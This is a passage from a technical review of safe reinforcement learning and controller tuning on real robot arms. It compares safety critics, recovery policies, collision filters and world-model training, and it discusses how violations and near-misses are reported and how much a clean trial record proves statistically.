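Engineers should keep the limits set outside the learner even when they interfere with learning, because a misleading score does less harm than a broken robot wrist. The data given to the learner should still indicate when a limit affected a trial.

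Some limits alter the controller's commands without stopping the trial. Suppose stiffness scales of 1.0 and 1.2 both require torque to change faster than the software allows. With rate limiting on, the arm may move almost identically at both settings, so the learner will rate them equally safe. If someone later runs the 1.2 setting with rate limiting off, the arm may behave quite differently. The engineer should record every trial in which the software altered a command, and keep the same limits after tuning.

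Other limits end the trial. A collision threshold set too low may stop a fast but harmless movement, and the learner will then avoid good settings. It is more dangerous to score an unsafe trial too well. If a safety stop ends a trial after one second, predicting the cost of the missing nine seconds from completed trials amounts to assuming that the arm would have behaved as well as it did in those trials. A trial that was about to hit a wall could then receive a good score. The early-stopping rule avoids this problem because it ends a trial only after its cost has reached that of the best trial. In their early-stopping experiments, Stenger and colleagues handled crashes separately, giving them pessimistic scores from the model.

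The engineer can make safety stops less frequent by giving the learner a stricter limit than the arm's software enforces. If the learner must keep the hand 5 cm from the wall and the software stops it at 2 cm, a trial in which the hand comes no closer than 4 cm still runs to the end. The learner then gets a score for the whole trial and a measurement of how far the hand crossed the 5 cm limit. But the extra 3 cm leaves less space for the task, so the best setting may be one the learner can't use.

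## Training neural-network policies on real arms

All the methods described so far tune a short list of numbers. Such a list isn't enough for plugging in a USB connector by sight, because the right movement depends on what the cameras show at each moment. A neural network can turn camera images and force readings directly into movements, and deep reinforcement learning can train that network on the arm itself.

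The network in one recent USB experiment is small by current standards, with two layers of 256 units, but the connections between those layers alone carry 65,536 weights. SafeOpt can't map a safe set over that many weights. It also infers that a setting is safe because a nearby one worked, but the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes hundreds of weights and leaves the arm's behaviour exactly the same, whereas a slight change to every weight can alter it completely. The learner in the USB experiment also makes about four training updates for each step the arm takes, so no version of the network lasts long enough for anyone to test it.

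Researchers therefore judge safety one action at a time, asking whether the arm can safely take action u in state x. (In this section, u is an action, not SafeOpt's upper bound.) An action might move the hand a few millimetres to the left. The state may include camera images as well as the hand's position, velocity and contact force.

### Predicting a failure and steering away from it

Two of the 2026 studies below build on a mechanism that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in *Recovery RL* (2020). *Recovery RL* trains a task policy only to do the task and a recovery policy only to move the robot away from danger. A third network, the safety critic, determines which policy controls the robot at each step.

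The critic estimates the risk Q of taking action u in state x:

Q(x, u) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(x′, u′)]

Here c is 1 if the state already violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, x′ and u′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten actions a second, a violation certain to happen in two seconds gives a risk of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the violation has a 50% chance of happening, the risk is about 0.41.

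The method then works as follows:

1. Before the task policy starts exploring, the researchers collect examples of violations and train the critic and the recovery policy on them.
2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate for that action is at or below a chosen limit, the robot carries it out.
4. If the estimate is above the limit, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.
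5. The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

Suppose the task policy proposes pushing forward, but the recovery policy takes over and pulls back. If the training data record only the pull, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as if the proposed push had caused it, so the task policy learns that pushing forward in that state makes no progress.

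A recovery policy offers less assurance than GoSafeOpt's backup controllers, which had already completed a safe trial. The recovery policy is another trained network, and it may do the wrong thing in situations missing from its training data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, which had to avoid obstacles using an overhead camera. They report a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method, though violations could still occur. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) had already used a safety critic in a method called SQRL, which changes how the task policy learns instead of handing control to a second policy. In one simulated task, SQRL kept the rate of falls during learning to 1%.

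### Handing over when the critic is unsure

A critic learns from recorded failures, so its estimate can be badly wrong in a situation unlike any of them. A Gaussian process becomes less certain far from its data by construction, but an ordinary network just returns a number. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train the critic to estimate its own uncertainty too. Along with the risk, the network outputs three numbers that give

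uncertainty = b / (ν(k − 1)).

The number ν describes how much evidence supports the risk estimate, and b and k describe how much the training targets scatter. With b at 1 and k at 3, the uncertainty is 0.1 when ν is 5 and 1 when ν is 0.5. Training penalises the network for assigning a high ν to a wrong prediction.

The critic's uncertainty estimate is itself learned, so it needs checking. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of one failure, in which the arm gets stuck between two ports on a circuit board. On 50 further recordings of the same failure, the uncertainty fell as the training data increased, as it should, at least for a failure the critic had seen.

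In Shithil and Liu's hardware experiment, a Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. The recovery policy took over if the estimated risk reached 0.65 or the uncertainty reached 0.45. They chose the limits that best separated safe from unsafe actions in recorded trials. With γ at 0.99, the estimated risk of a violation that is certain to happen reaches 0.65 about 4.2 seconds beforehand. But if the estimate were a true probability, the risk limit would allow an action with a 60% chance of causing a violation at the next step.

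The researchers trained each method in three independent three-hour sessions, starting from 50 successful demonstrations. They then ran the final policy from each session 50 times. The table gives averages over the sessions, with the standard deviation for unsafe events.

| Method | Success of final policy | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a system for learning on real robots | 71% | 56 ± 7 |
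| SAC, a standard learning algorithm | 61% | 49 ± 4 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 ± 6 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 68% | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI, risk limit only | 66% | 32 ± 5 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty limits | 83% | 15 ± 4 |

SEVI had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style method and learned the task better. With the risk limit alone, the new critic did little better than the old one, so nearly all of the improvement came from the uncertainty limit. Both methods used the same recovery policy, which makes the comparison a fair test of the critics, but it doesn't test the original SQRL, which had no recovery policy.

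The arm still had an unsafe event about every twelve minutes, compared with every five minutes for the SQRL-style method. An event meant entering a forbidden area or exceeding a force limit, whose value the paper doesn't give. A continuous failure counted once, however long it lasted. The counts also exclude the 50 recorded failures needed to set the two limits. That is more than three times as many as SEVI had in an average session, although the researchers could choose how hard those failures were.

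SEVI had 30% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style method when a simulated arm pulled a block from a stack, but only 13.4% fewer when it carried a nut to a peg. In the nut task, the arm could fail while grasping, carrying or inserting, and those failures were harder for the critic to predict.

### Failures that need a person

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "intervention-requiring failures", its term for failures after which a person has to clean up, replace something or fetch an object the robot can no longer reach. A missed grasp doesn't count, because the robot can try again. Engineers care about these failures because each one interrupts the training.

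They taught a Franka Panda arm three tasks, and each had its own failure:

- Push an object to a target behind a wall. It failed if the object, which they treated as fragile, hit the wall.
- Push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving. It failed if there was a collision.
- Kick a ball toward a target on uneven artificial turf. It failed if the ball rolled out of bounds.

Their critic uses a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next, to simulate the next few steps under the task policy. It adds up the predicted violations, counting later ones for less, and if the total exceeds a limit, a recovery policy takes over. People supplied the examples by steering the arm through successful attempts, recoveries and deliberate failures, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The world model and the recovery policy then stayed fixed while the task policy learned.

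Across 50 training trials per task, the arm had on average 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4, the same learning method without protection. This figure isn't comparable with SEVI's 57.1%, because the method SEVI was compared with also had a recovery policy. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison in simulation by replacing their world model with the critic from *Recovery RL*. Depending on the task, 12% to 48% fewer trials failed with the world model than with the critic, though the smallest difference was well within the variation between runs.

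They also count real failures differently, as the number of time steps spent in failure. At five steps a second, an object pressed against the wall for two seconds could add ten to the total, while a brief knock would add one. Part of the 73.1% may therefore reflect shorter failures.

The protection may have slowed learning a little. Li and colleagues report that performance rose by 11.3% on average, which matches the protected method's gain over its starting policies. By the same calculation, the unprotected method gained 15%, but the protected policy finished with a higher score in two of the three tasks. Neither comparison is conclusive because the scores vary so much between trials.

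### Going back to a safer position

An arm can recover without using a learned movement. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves joint positions during a trial whenever the predicted risk is low. If the risk rises, the arm backs up to a saved position and the policy generates a new action. The policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They choose actions partly at random, so a second attempt may go differently.

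Moving back is important because a new action from the same position often isn't enough. In simulation, 16.6% of trials ended in a collision, a stuck arm or uncontrolled motion when the policy chose a new action without moving back, compared with 5.2% when the arm moved back first. On three real tasks with 25 trials each, the full method reduced hazards by about 78%. However, a position counts as safe based only on low predicted risk, and moving the arm back doesn't undo changes to objects, such as a dropped cup. The policy stays frozen throughout, so these figures don't cover learning.

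Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use no critic in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They record one successful demonstration that avoids obstacles. During training, if the hand strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of that path, the system steers it back. If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the arm returns to a marked point and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training, the policy inserted a USB connector in all 50 test trials, compared with 20 of 50 for SERL.

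This rule needs no recorded failures, and an engineer can inspect it, but the demonstrated path protects the arm only from obstacles that were there during the demonstration. For a fixed socket on a bench, the rule may well be the better choice.

### Shrinking a movement before it causes a collision

A critic predicts trouble from experience. When collision is the only concern and the location of everything is known, a computer can instead check the proposed movement geometrically. Johansson and colleagues used a filter of this general kind to reject a whole plan, while *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) corrects each action as the arm moves.

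The method treats each posture of a seven-jointed arm as a point with one coordinate per joint. An action is a small change in those coordinates, so the postures the arm can reach in one step form a small box around the current one. The computer samples 1,024 random postures in the box, plus 28 around the current and proposed postures, and checks each for collisions in a virtual copy of the scene. If too many collide, it cuts away the parts of the box that contain them and samples again, for up to twelve rounds. The remaining region has flat sides, and collisions inside it should be rare.

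The computer then scales the action to fit:

safe action = (distance to the edge of the region / distance to the edge of the box) × proposed action

Both distances are measured in the direction of the proposed movement. If the region extends 40% as far as the box, the arm moves 40% of the proposed distance. This scaling applies even if the proposed action would have stayed inside the region, so the arm slows down as it approaches an obstacle. If the twelve rounds do not produce an acceptable region, the arm moves toward the centre of the region it has.

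The guarantee concerns the region:

P(more than a fraction ε of the region is in collision) ≤ δ

with ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.005. In other words, the computer can be 99.5% confident that at most 2% of the region is unsafe. To turn this into a statement about the arm, Beaudin and colleagues assume that the policy's actions are spread evenly over the region. A policy reaching for a can beside a bottle may aim at the unsafe 2% much more often. Even with evenly spread actions, a 2% risk at each step would add up to an 87% chance of at least one collision in 100 steps.

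There is also a discrepancy in the numbers. The theorem requires at least

2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²)

samples, where τ is a constant that the paper sets to 0.5. That comes to about 2,120, and the experiments used 1,024. With that many samples, the same formula gives a confidence of about 92%, not 99.5%.

The measured results are much better than the 2% guarantee. In 200 simulated trials with a Franka arm in a cluttered bin, the arm was in collision for 31.3% of time steps without protection and 0.04% with it (the paper's text gives 0.02%). The hardware test used a UFactory xArm7, with an obstacle placed in the usual path of a policy trained without one.

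| Condition | Task completed | Trials with a collision | Time per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 16 of 25 | Not applicable | 49 s |
| Obstacle, no protection | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 54 s |
| Obstacle with X-Safe | 11 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 97 s |

The drop from 13 successes to 11 could be chance, but the change in collisions can't be. The main drawbacks were the time required and a new kind of failure, in which the policy pushed the arm toward the obstacle, the protection pushed it away, and the arm moved back and forth without finishing the task. In 20 further trials, the computer estimated the obstacle's position from a camera and treated the obstacle as 2 mm larger, and again there were no collisions.

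The method assumes quasi-static surroundings, meaning that objects stay still while the computer checks the next movement. New objects can appear between checks if the cameras detect them and the computer adds them to the virtual scene. Beaudin and colleagues showed this with a box that appeared partway through a movement, while a person tried to steer the arm into obstacles. They leave moving obstacles, such as people, to future work. The method also doesn't account for contact force, so it wouldn't help an arm press a connector into a socket. They didn't use it while a policy was learning, but they suggest doing so to let the policy adapt to the corrections.

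### Practising collisions in a predicted video

Exploring inside a world model can't damage anything. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes this approach with a vision-language-action model. Its world model is a video generator that predicts the next eight frames from the current image, the instruction and the next eight actions. It learned to do this from recordings, whereas a physics simulator calculates motion from masses, friction and contact. The recordings came from a physics simulator, with 750 trials with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks.

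For each starting image, the policy proposes 16 sequences of actions and the world model generates a video of each. One network scores how well the task goes. Another predicts the chance of touching an obstacle at each step, and the average of the 16 highest chances becomes the cost of the attempt. The learner then compares each attempt with the other 15:

A = A_task − ηA_cost

Each attempt gets a value A = A_task − η A_cost, where A_task is how many standard deviations its task score is above the group's average, and A_cost is the same measure for its cost. The weight η sets how much safety counts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For example, if an attempt's task score is one standard deviation above average and its cost is two above, an η of 0.2 gives an A of 0.6, and the policy learns to make such attempts more often despite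 the risk. Raising η to 0.6 lowers A to −0.2, and the policy learns to make them less often.

The weight adjusts itself during training:

η ← max(0, η + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2))

If the average cost is 0.4, η rises by only 0.01 per update. Training lasted 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value had a strong influence. In one simulated task, the policy finished without a collision in 38% of trials when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6, so choosing the highest value for safety would have given the worst result of the three.

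The researchers then tested the method on five real tasks with Franka arms, one of which needed two arms. They adapted it using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe data from the real robots. They ran each method ten times per task, with a box in the arm's way. The trained policy completed the task without touching the box in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18 of 50 for SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. The overall difference is probably real, but ten trials show very little about any single task, and the researchers urge caution about the small number of trials.

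The number of collisions also isn't clear from the 35 safe successes. In three more trials, the policy completed the task but touched the box. It failed in the remaining twelve, and the results don't separate harmless failures from collisions, so between 3 and 15 trials involved contact. The cost also doesn't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

In simulation, the policy lost most of its advantage over SafeVLA when the obstacles were moved. With obstacles placed as in training, it finished safely in 53.25% of trials, against 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles farther along the path, it finished safely in 49.62%, against 49.50% for SafeVLA. Training in a predicted video avoids the risk of exploring on the arm, but the method has no way to intervene if the trained policy heads for a collision, and *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight.

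### Fewer unsafe events, not none

SafeOpt and its successors are designed to avoid any violations during the whole run, whereas most of the studies in this section try only to reduce them. X-Safe comes closest to SafeOpt's standard, but Beaudin and colleagues didn't test it during learning. SafeDojo sets a budget for the average predicted cost during training, but none of the studies sets a limit in advance on the number of real unsafe events. A method with 15 unsafe events in a session can therefore count as a success because another method had 35.

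There are good reasons to accept this. A controller with three stiffness scales can't find a USB socket by sight, so the stricter standard can be met only on easier tasks. Its guarantees also depend on bounds that engineers can't supply, so the difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Many of these failures are quick to fix. If each of SEVI's 15 events took a minute, fixing them would take 15 minutes of a three-hour session. The usual alternative is a person who watches the arm and takes over when necessary, but Liu and colleagues point out that people get tired and react inconsistently.

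The argument depends on every failure doing little damage. A count of failures can't establish that, because a method could halve the count without preventing the most damaging ones. A critic learns to recognise the failures that someone recorded. On a motherboard, those are likely to be bumps and jams, while the most damaging failure may be one that nobody demonstrated.

Critics are also less reliable when conditions change. SEVI's critic flagged 82% of unsafe USB trials in familiar surroundings, but only 57% after Shithil and Liu rearranged the cables and added unfamiliar objects. The SQRL-style critic flagged 51% under the same changes. Learning can cause a similar shift by itself, because an improving policy takes the arm to places it has never been.

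The choice of limit adds another risk. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared safety critics with the known answer for a simple simulated system. The SQRL critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on where the researchers set the limit. When Shithil and Liu changed both of SEVI's limits by 20%, the success rate in the USB task moved by less than 5%. They don't report how the number of unsafe events changed, which an engineer would need to know.

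One unsafe event every twelve minutes may be acceptable when the connector costs a few dollars, the arm is behind a fence, and the policy learns a skill that no hand-tuned controller has. The same rate would be indefensible with a person's hand near the socket. The engineer should set the force limits in the arm's own software, assuming that the critic will miss the next failure.

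## Violations, damage and near-misses that have been reported

Researchers rarely publish a list of what went wrong while a robot was learning, so the record comes mostly from plots, remarks about the hardware, and the results of comparison methods that performed badly. For arms, this record contains many violations and some near-misses.

No broken arms or injuries were reported in the arm experiments described so far. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because labs wouldn't normally record a repair or an injury in a paper about a learning algorithm. Reports of ordinary factory accidents don't help, because they involve arms repeating a finished program and so don't show how risky it is to let an algorithm try new settings.

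### Unstable trials on a Kuka arm

In their 2016 study, Marco and colleagues had a seven-joint Kuka arm balance a pole hinged to its hand, for two minutes per trial. The search chose weights for a standard design method, the linear quadratic regulator, which calculates the controller's gains from those weights and a model of the pole. Every set of gains the method produces keeps the modelled pole upright.

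Some of the controllers were unstable on the real arm. A trial ended when the arm exceeded a limit on its acceleration or a safety limit on the position of its hand. Each trial that ended this way was a violation, and also a near-miss because stopping the arm kept it from going further.

The cause was the difference between the model and the machine, which the researchers increased on purpose in two of their three searches by fitting a pole twice as long while keeping the model of the short one. This made the initial controller unstable, so these two searches lacked the safe seed that SafeOpt needs to start. Both still found a stable controller with good performance, the two-parameter search after 20 trials and the four-parameter search after 46.

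The four-parameter search produced unstable controllers throughout its 50 trials. The search rule makes this likely because it picks the most informative trial, even if that trial may go badly. Marco and colleagues accepted these failures because stopping the arm at its limits did no harm.

The paper plots the unstable trials but gives no total. The data also don't show how serious each one was, because every unstable trial in a search received the same fixed cost, whether the arm drifted slowly past the position limit or jerked violently. For stable trials, the cost leaves out the first 30 seconds, so a rough start that stayed within the limits didn't affect it.

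The plot leaves out other trials. The researchers ran a few experiments beforehand to choose the model's settings, and restarted the four-parameter search twice to adjust those settings and the fixed cost. They don't say how many trials the abandoned searches took or how many of those were unstable.

The researchers deserve credit for mentioning the restarts, since such details are easily left out. The abstract of Marco-Valle's thesis, *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning*, describes the same work on the arm as improving an existing controller "in a handful of experiments without human intervention". The search had 50 trials and two restarts, which a reader of the abstract alone would not expect.

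### The wider record

The table sorts the main events that experimenters have disclosed, with arms first.

| Study | Event | Category | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | Kuka arm exceeded a limit and the trial ended | Violation and near-miss | No total |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Kuka arm sent a puck too near the table's edge | Violation | About 65 in 360 trials with three comparison methods, 0 in 120 with SafeAPT |
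| Shithil and Liu | Franka arm entered a forbidden area or pressed too hard | Violation | On average 15 to 56 per session, depending on the method |
| Beaudin and colleagues | xArm7 hit an obstacle with its protection off | Violation | 25 of 25 trials |
| Sukhija and colleagues | Backup controller turned a Franka arm away from a wall | Near-miss | At least 1 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Quadrotor crashed, ending the experiment | Probably damage | 1 |
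| Marco, Baumann and colleagues | Legged robot's failed jumps, including automatic motor shutdowns | Near-miss, some with falls | 10 of 50 trials |

Many of the violations come from comparison methods that lacked some protection, so they show how much that protection helps, not how often accidents happen in a careful lab. The limits also differ in how close they are to harm, from a puck that stops 9 cm from the table's edge to an arm that touches a real obstacle.

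A count of violations, breakages and stops would leave out events like the next two, which also put strain on a machine. Fröhlich and colleagues saw a pendulum come close to damaging their equipment, but they don't mention a stop. In the experiment by Chebotar and colleagues, the Panda forced its gripper open on a drawer handle without breaking any part or violating a safety constraint.

### A race car with the wrong model settings

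Experimenters rarely trace a violation to a particular cause. The clearest case is a 2019 race car study by Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann. According to Stenger and colleagues, it reports safety violations caused by wrongly specified Gaussian process settings. Wischnewski's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*, also covers the study and explains how the researchers chose those settings.

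The SafeOpt algorithm tuned a single number, θ, once per lap. This number scaled the acceleration limit in the car's planning software, so a higher θ meant a faster lap with less grip in reserve. Three safety constraints, applied to the worst moment of each lap, limited how much the wheels slipped, how much more the front tyres slid sideways than the rear ones, and how far the car strayed from its planned path.

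The model started with a guess about each of these quantities:

m(θ) = b exp(5.5(θ − 1))

where b is the limit. The guess reaches the limit at θ = 1 and about three times the limit at θ = 1.2. It came from experience with manual driving, which suggested that values below 1 were not critical for safety. The length scale was 0.04, so that each lap would be informative only about settings within roughly 0.02 to 0.04.

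These choices can determine whether the algorithm counts a setting as safe. Suppose the car were allowed to stray at most 0.5 m from its path. The model's initial uncertainty about the car's deviation was 0.1 m, and β was 2. At θ = 0.9, the guess is 0.29 m and the upper bound is 0.49 m, so the algorithm would count that setting as safe before the car had driven a lap.

Suppose a lap at θ = 0.96 produces an error of 0.30 m, with negligible measurement noise. The table shows the model's resulting prediction for θ = 1, computed with the study's kernel.

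| Length scale | Predicted error | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.45 m | 0.63 m | Not certified |
| 0.16 | 0.41 m | 0.48 m | Certified |

If the tyres start to slide just below θ = 1 and the real error there is 0.6 m, using the longer length scale leads to a violation, even though the measurements are the same in both rows. If a controller on an arm began to shake at some stiffness, the model would be wrong in the same way.

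Wischnewski and colleagues warn that a wrong initial guess can create risk, and they describe their kernel and guess as conservative choices. These choices evidently did not prevent violations, but the review doesn't specify how many there were, how serious they were, or whether they happened in simulation or on the track. The study's abstract mentions only safe operation in simulation and a successful test on the full-size car.

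### How few studies there are

Too few comparable studies exist to estimate a failure rate for safe tuning on arms. The tables in the review by Stenger and colleagues list only one study under both manipulation and safe exploration, a 2017 study of a soft gripper by Nishimura and colleagues.

At least 11 of the 17 manipulation studies are also listed under plain Bayesian optimization, which does not forbid risky trials. Three more, the two PR2 studies and the screwdriver study, model failures but allow them. Eleven of the 16 safe exploration studies used lab demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, or industrial equipment.

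The count of one depends partly on how the review sorts its entries. It classifies pole-balancing arms as lab demonstrators. It lists the hockey experiment by Kaushik and colleagues under "other", although the experiment used a Kuka arm and also appears in the list for safe exploration. The tables omit the Franka experiment by Sukhija and colleagues, as well as the steering study by Menn and colleagues, which the review discusses in its text. Adding the hockey arm and the Franka arm brings the total to three, which is still far too few to estimate a failure rate.

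The review's 17 medical entries include machines that touch people, such as an arm exoskeleton, robots that feed people and a robot for training the upper limbs. None of the 17 is among the 16 entries listed for safe exploration. These studies therefore provide no evidence about safe exploration where an injury would be most likely. The researchers were not necessarily careless, since the tables classify algorithms and such a device may have mechanical stops or strict force limits.

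### What a clean record is worth

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without any violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Applied to some of the clean records described earlier, the formula gives these limits.

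| Record without a violation | Trials | Upper limit per trial |
|---|---|---|
| First quadrotor flights by Berkenkamp and colleagues | 30 | 9.5% |
| Hockey arm with SafeAPT | 120 | 2.5% |
| Franka arm beside a wall, for each method | 150 | 2.0% |
| Four-legged robot tuned by Widmer and colleagues | 300 | 1.0% |

These are the highest plausible rates given the records, and the true rates may be much lower. But at a rate of 2%, a new run of 50 trials would have a 64% chance of at least one violation. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a violation. At two minutes per trial, as on the Kuka arm, that is 100 hours of motion, plus the time to reset the arm.

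Even these limits are valid only if the trials in a tuning run are alike and independent, and they are neither. A learner usually starts near the safe seed, tests the edge of the safe set and later returns to settings that are already well tested. Averaging over all trials hides the higher risk of some of them. If about 30 of the 150 trials with GoSafeOpt were risky, as estimated earlier, the upper limit for a risky trial is 9.5%, not 2%. For a setting that the arm has already run ten times, the actual risk is probably far below either figure.

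The trials in a run also share the same kernel, β and seed, so if one of these is wrong, it is wrong in every trial. It may therefore make sense to count runs instead of trials. Three clean runs are compatible with a violation in up to 63% of runs. All three took place on the same arm beside the same wall, so they are even weaker evidence about other arms. If we count set-ups instead, one clean set-up is compatible with a violation in up to 95% of set-ups.

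Fiedler and colleagues found that a constant β was far riskier on some of their artificial test functions than on others. An engineer can't tell from three runs without a violation which kind of function an arm resembles.

Results at the same setting can also vary because the machine or its surroundings change, which the race-car study calls repetition uncertainty. As laps at one setting accumulate, the uncertainty predicted by an ordinary Gaussian process shrinks almost to zero, yet wind or dirt on the track can still make the next lap different. On an arm, a gearbox that warms up or a cable that works loose can have the same effect.

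Finally, results without violations may be easier to publish. If the true violation rate were 1% per trial, 22% of labs that ran 150 independent trials would see no violation. If only those labs published their results, the literature would report no violations. The strength of this effect in robotics is unknown, but some labs do publish their failures, as the table of incidents shows.

A clean record is some evidence that a method is safe, but it can't show on its own that the method is safe enough to use near a person. Engineers also have other grounds for trusting a method, such as the logic of its safety rule and its behaviour in simulation.

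### Trials and repairs that leave no record

The most obvious omission is the preparatory trials, when people know least about how an arm will behave. Sukhija and colleagues don't say how many trials the Franka arm ran before its search, and the race-car researchers don't say how many test runs they used to set their model's uncertainty.

Omitting a few trials can noticeably change the statistics. Suppose a lab publishes 150 clean trials but leaves out 20 preparatory ones, one of which broke a limit. The full record is one violation in 170 trials, which raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 2.0% to about 2.8%. More importantly, the record would no longer be clean, and readers would want to know what happened in that trial.

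Violation counts also leave out stops by an operator. A nervous operator stops more trials than a relaxed one, which turns some possible violations into near-misses but also interrupts some harmless trials. Two labs with the same arm and algorithm could therefore report different violation counts only because different people held the stop switch.

Repairs are harder to trace to a particular trial. The cause is obvious when a gripper snaps during a collision, but not when a gearbox wears out after weeks of shaking. By then, the lab may have used the arm for several projects and published the paper about the tuning.

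The review's ten-point checklist for reporting benchmark results covers the search space, the number of repetitions, the model, the computing time and the statistical test, but has no item for violations, stops or damage. The checklist is for the plain loop, which most of the manipulation studies used, so a lab could complete every item without reporting that its arm hit the table. Elsewhere, the review says that the number of violations can be informative when a task has safety limits, and that benchmark tasks should specify how to handle failures.

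### What a useful account would contain

A lab could close most of these gaps with a short table in an appendix.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every hardware trial, including preparation and abandoned searches | Otherwise nobody can calculate a rate |
| Each safety limit and its distance from actual harm | A violation may be a collision or only a crossed line |
| The worst value of each safety measurement in each trial | Readers can see how close the safe trials came |
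| Every early stop, with its time and cause | Near-misses become visible |
| Whether the setting was certified or risky | The two kinds of trial need separate rates |
| The model's settings and how the lab chose them | A violation can then point to a wrong assumption |
| Inspections, replaced parts and recalibrations | Slow damage may show up here first |

The worst values would often be more informative than the number of violations. Suppose two arms each complete 50 trials in which they must stay at least 2 cm from a wall. One never comes within 6 cm of it, and the other comes within 2.1 cm eight times. Neither violates the limit, but an engineer should worry much more about the second arm, because a small change in friction could push it over.

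The number of early stops would also show how thoroughly a trial run tested the safeguard. If a backup controller took over five times and worked each time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be 45%, even assuming the five cases were independent and alike. After thirty successful takeovers, the limit falls to 9.5%. Readers can't tell which case applies from a statement that all 150 trials were safe.

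Little of this would require new equipment. The computer that monitored the Franka arm beside the wall could have automatically saved the closest approach and the number of takeovers. A person would need to record only what the computer can't observe, such as why someone pressed the stop button and which part the lab replaced afterwards.
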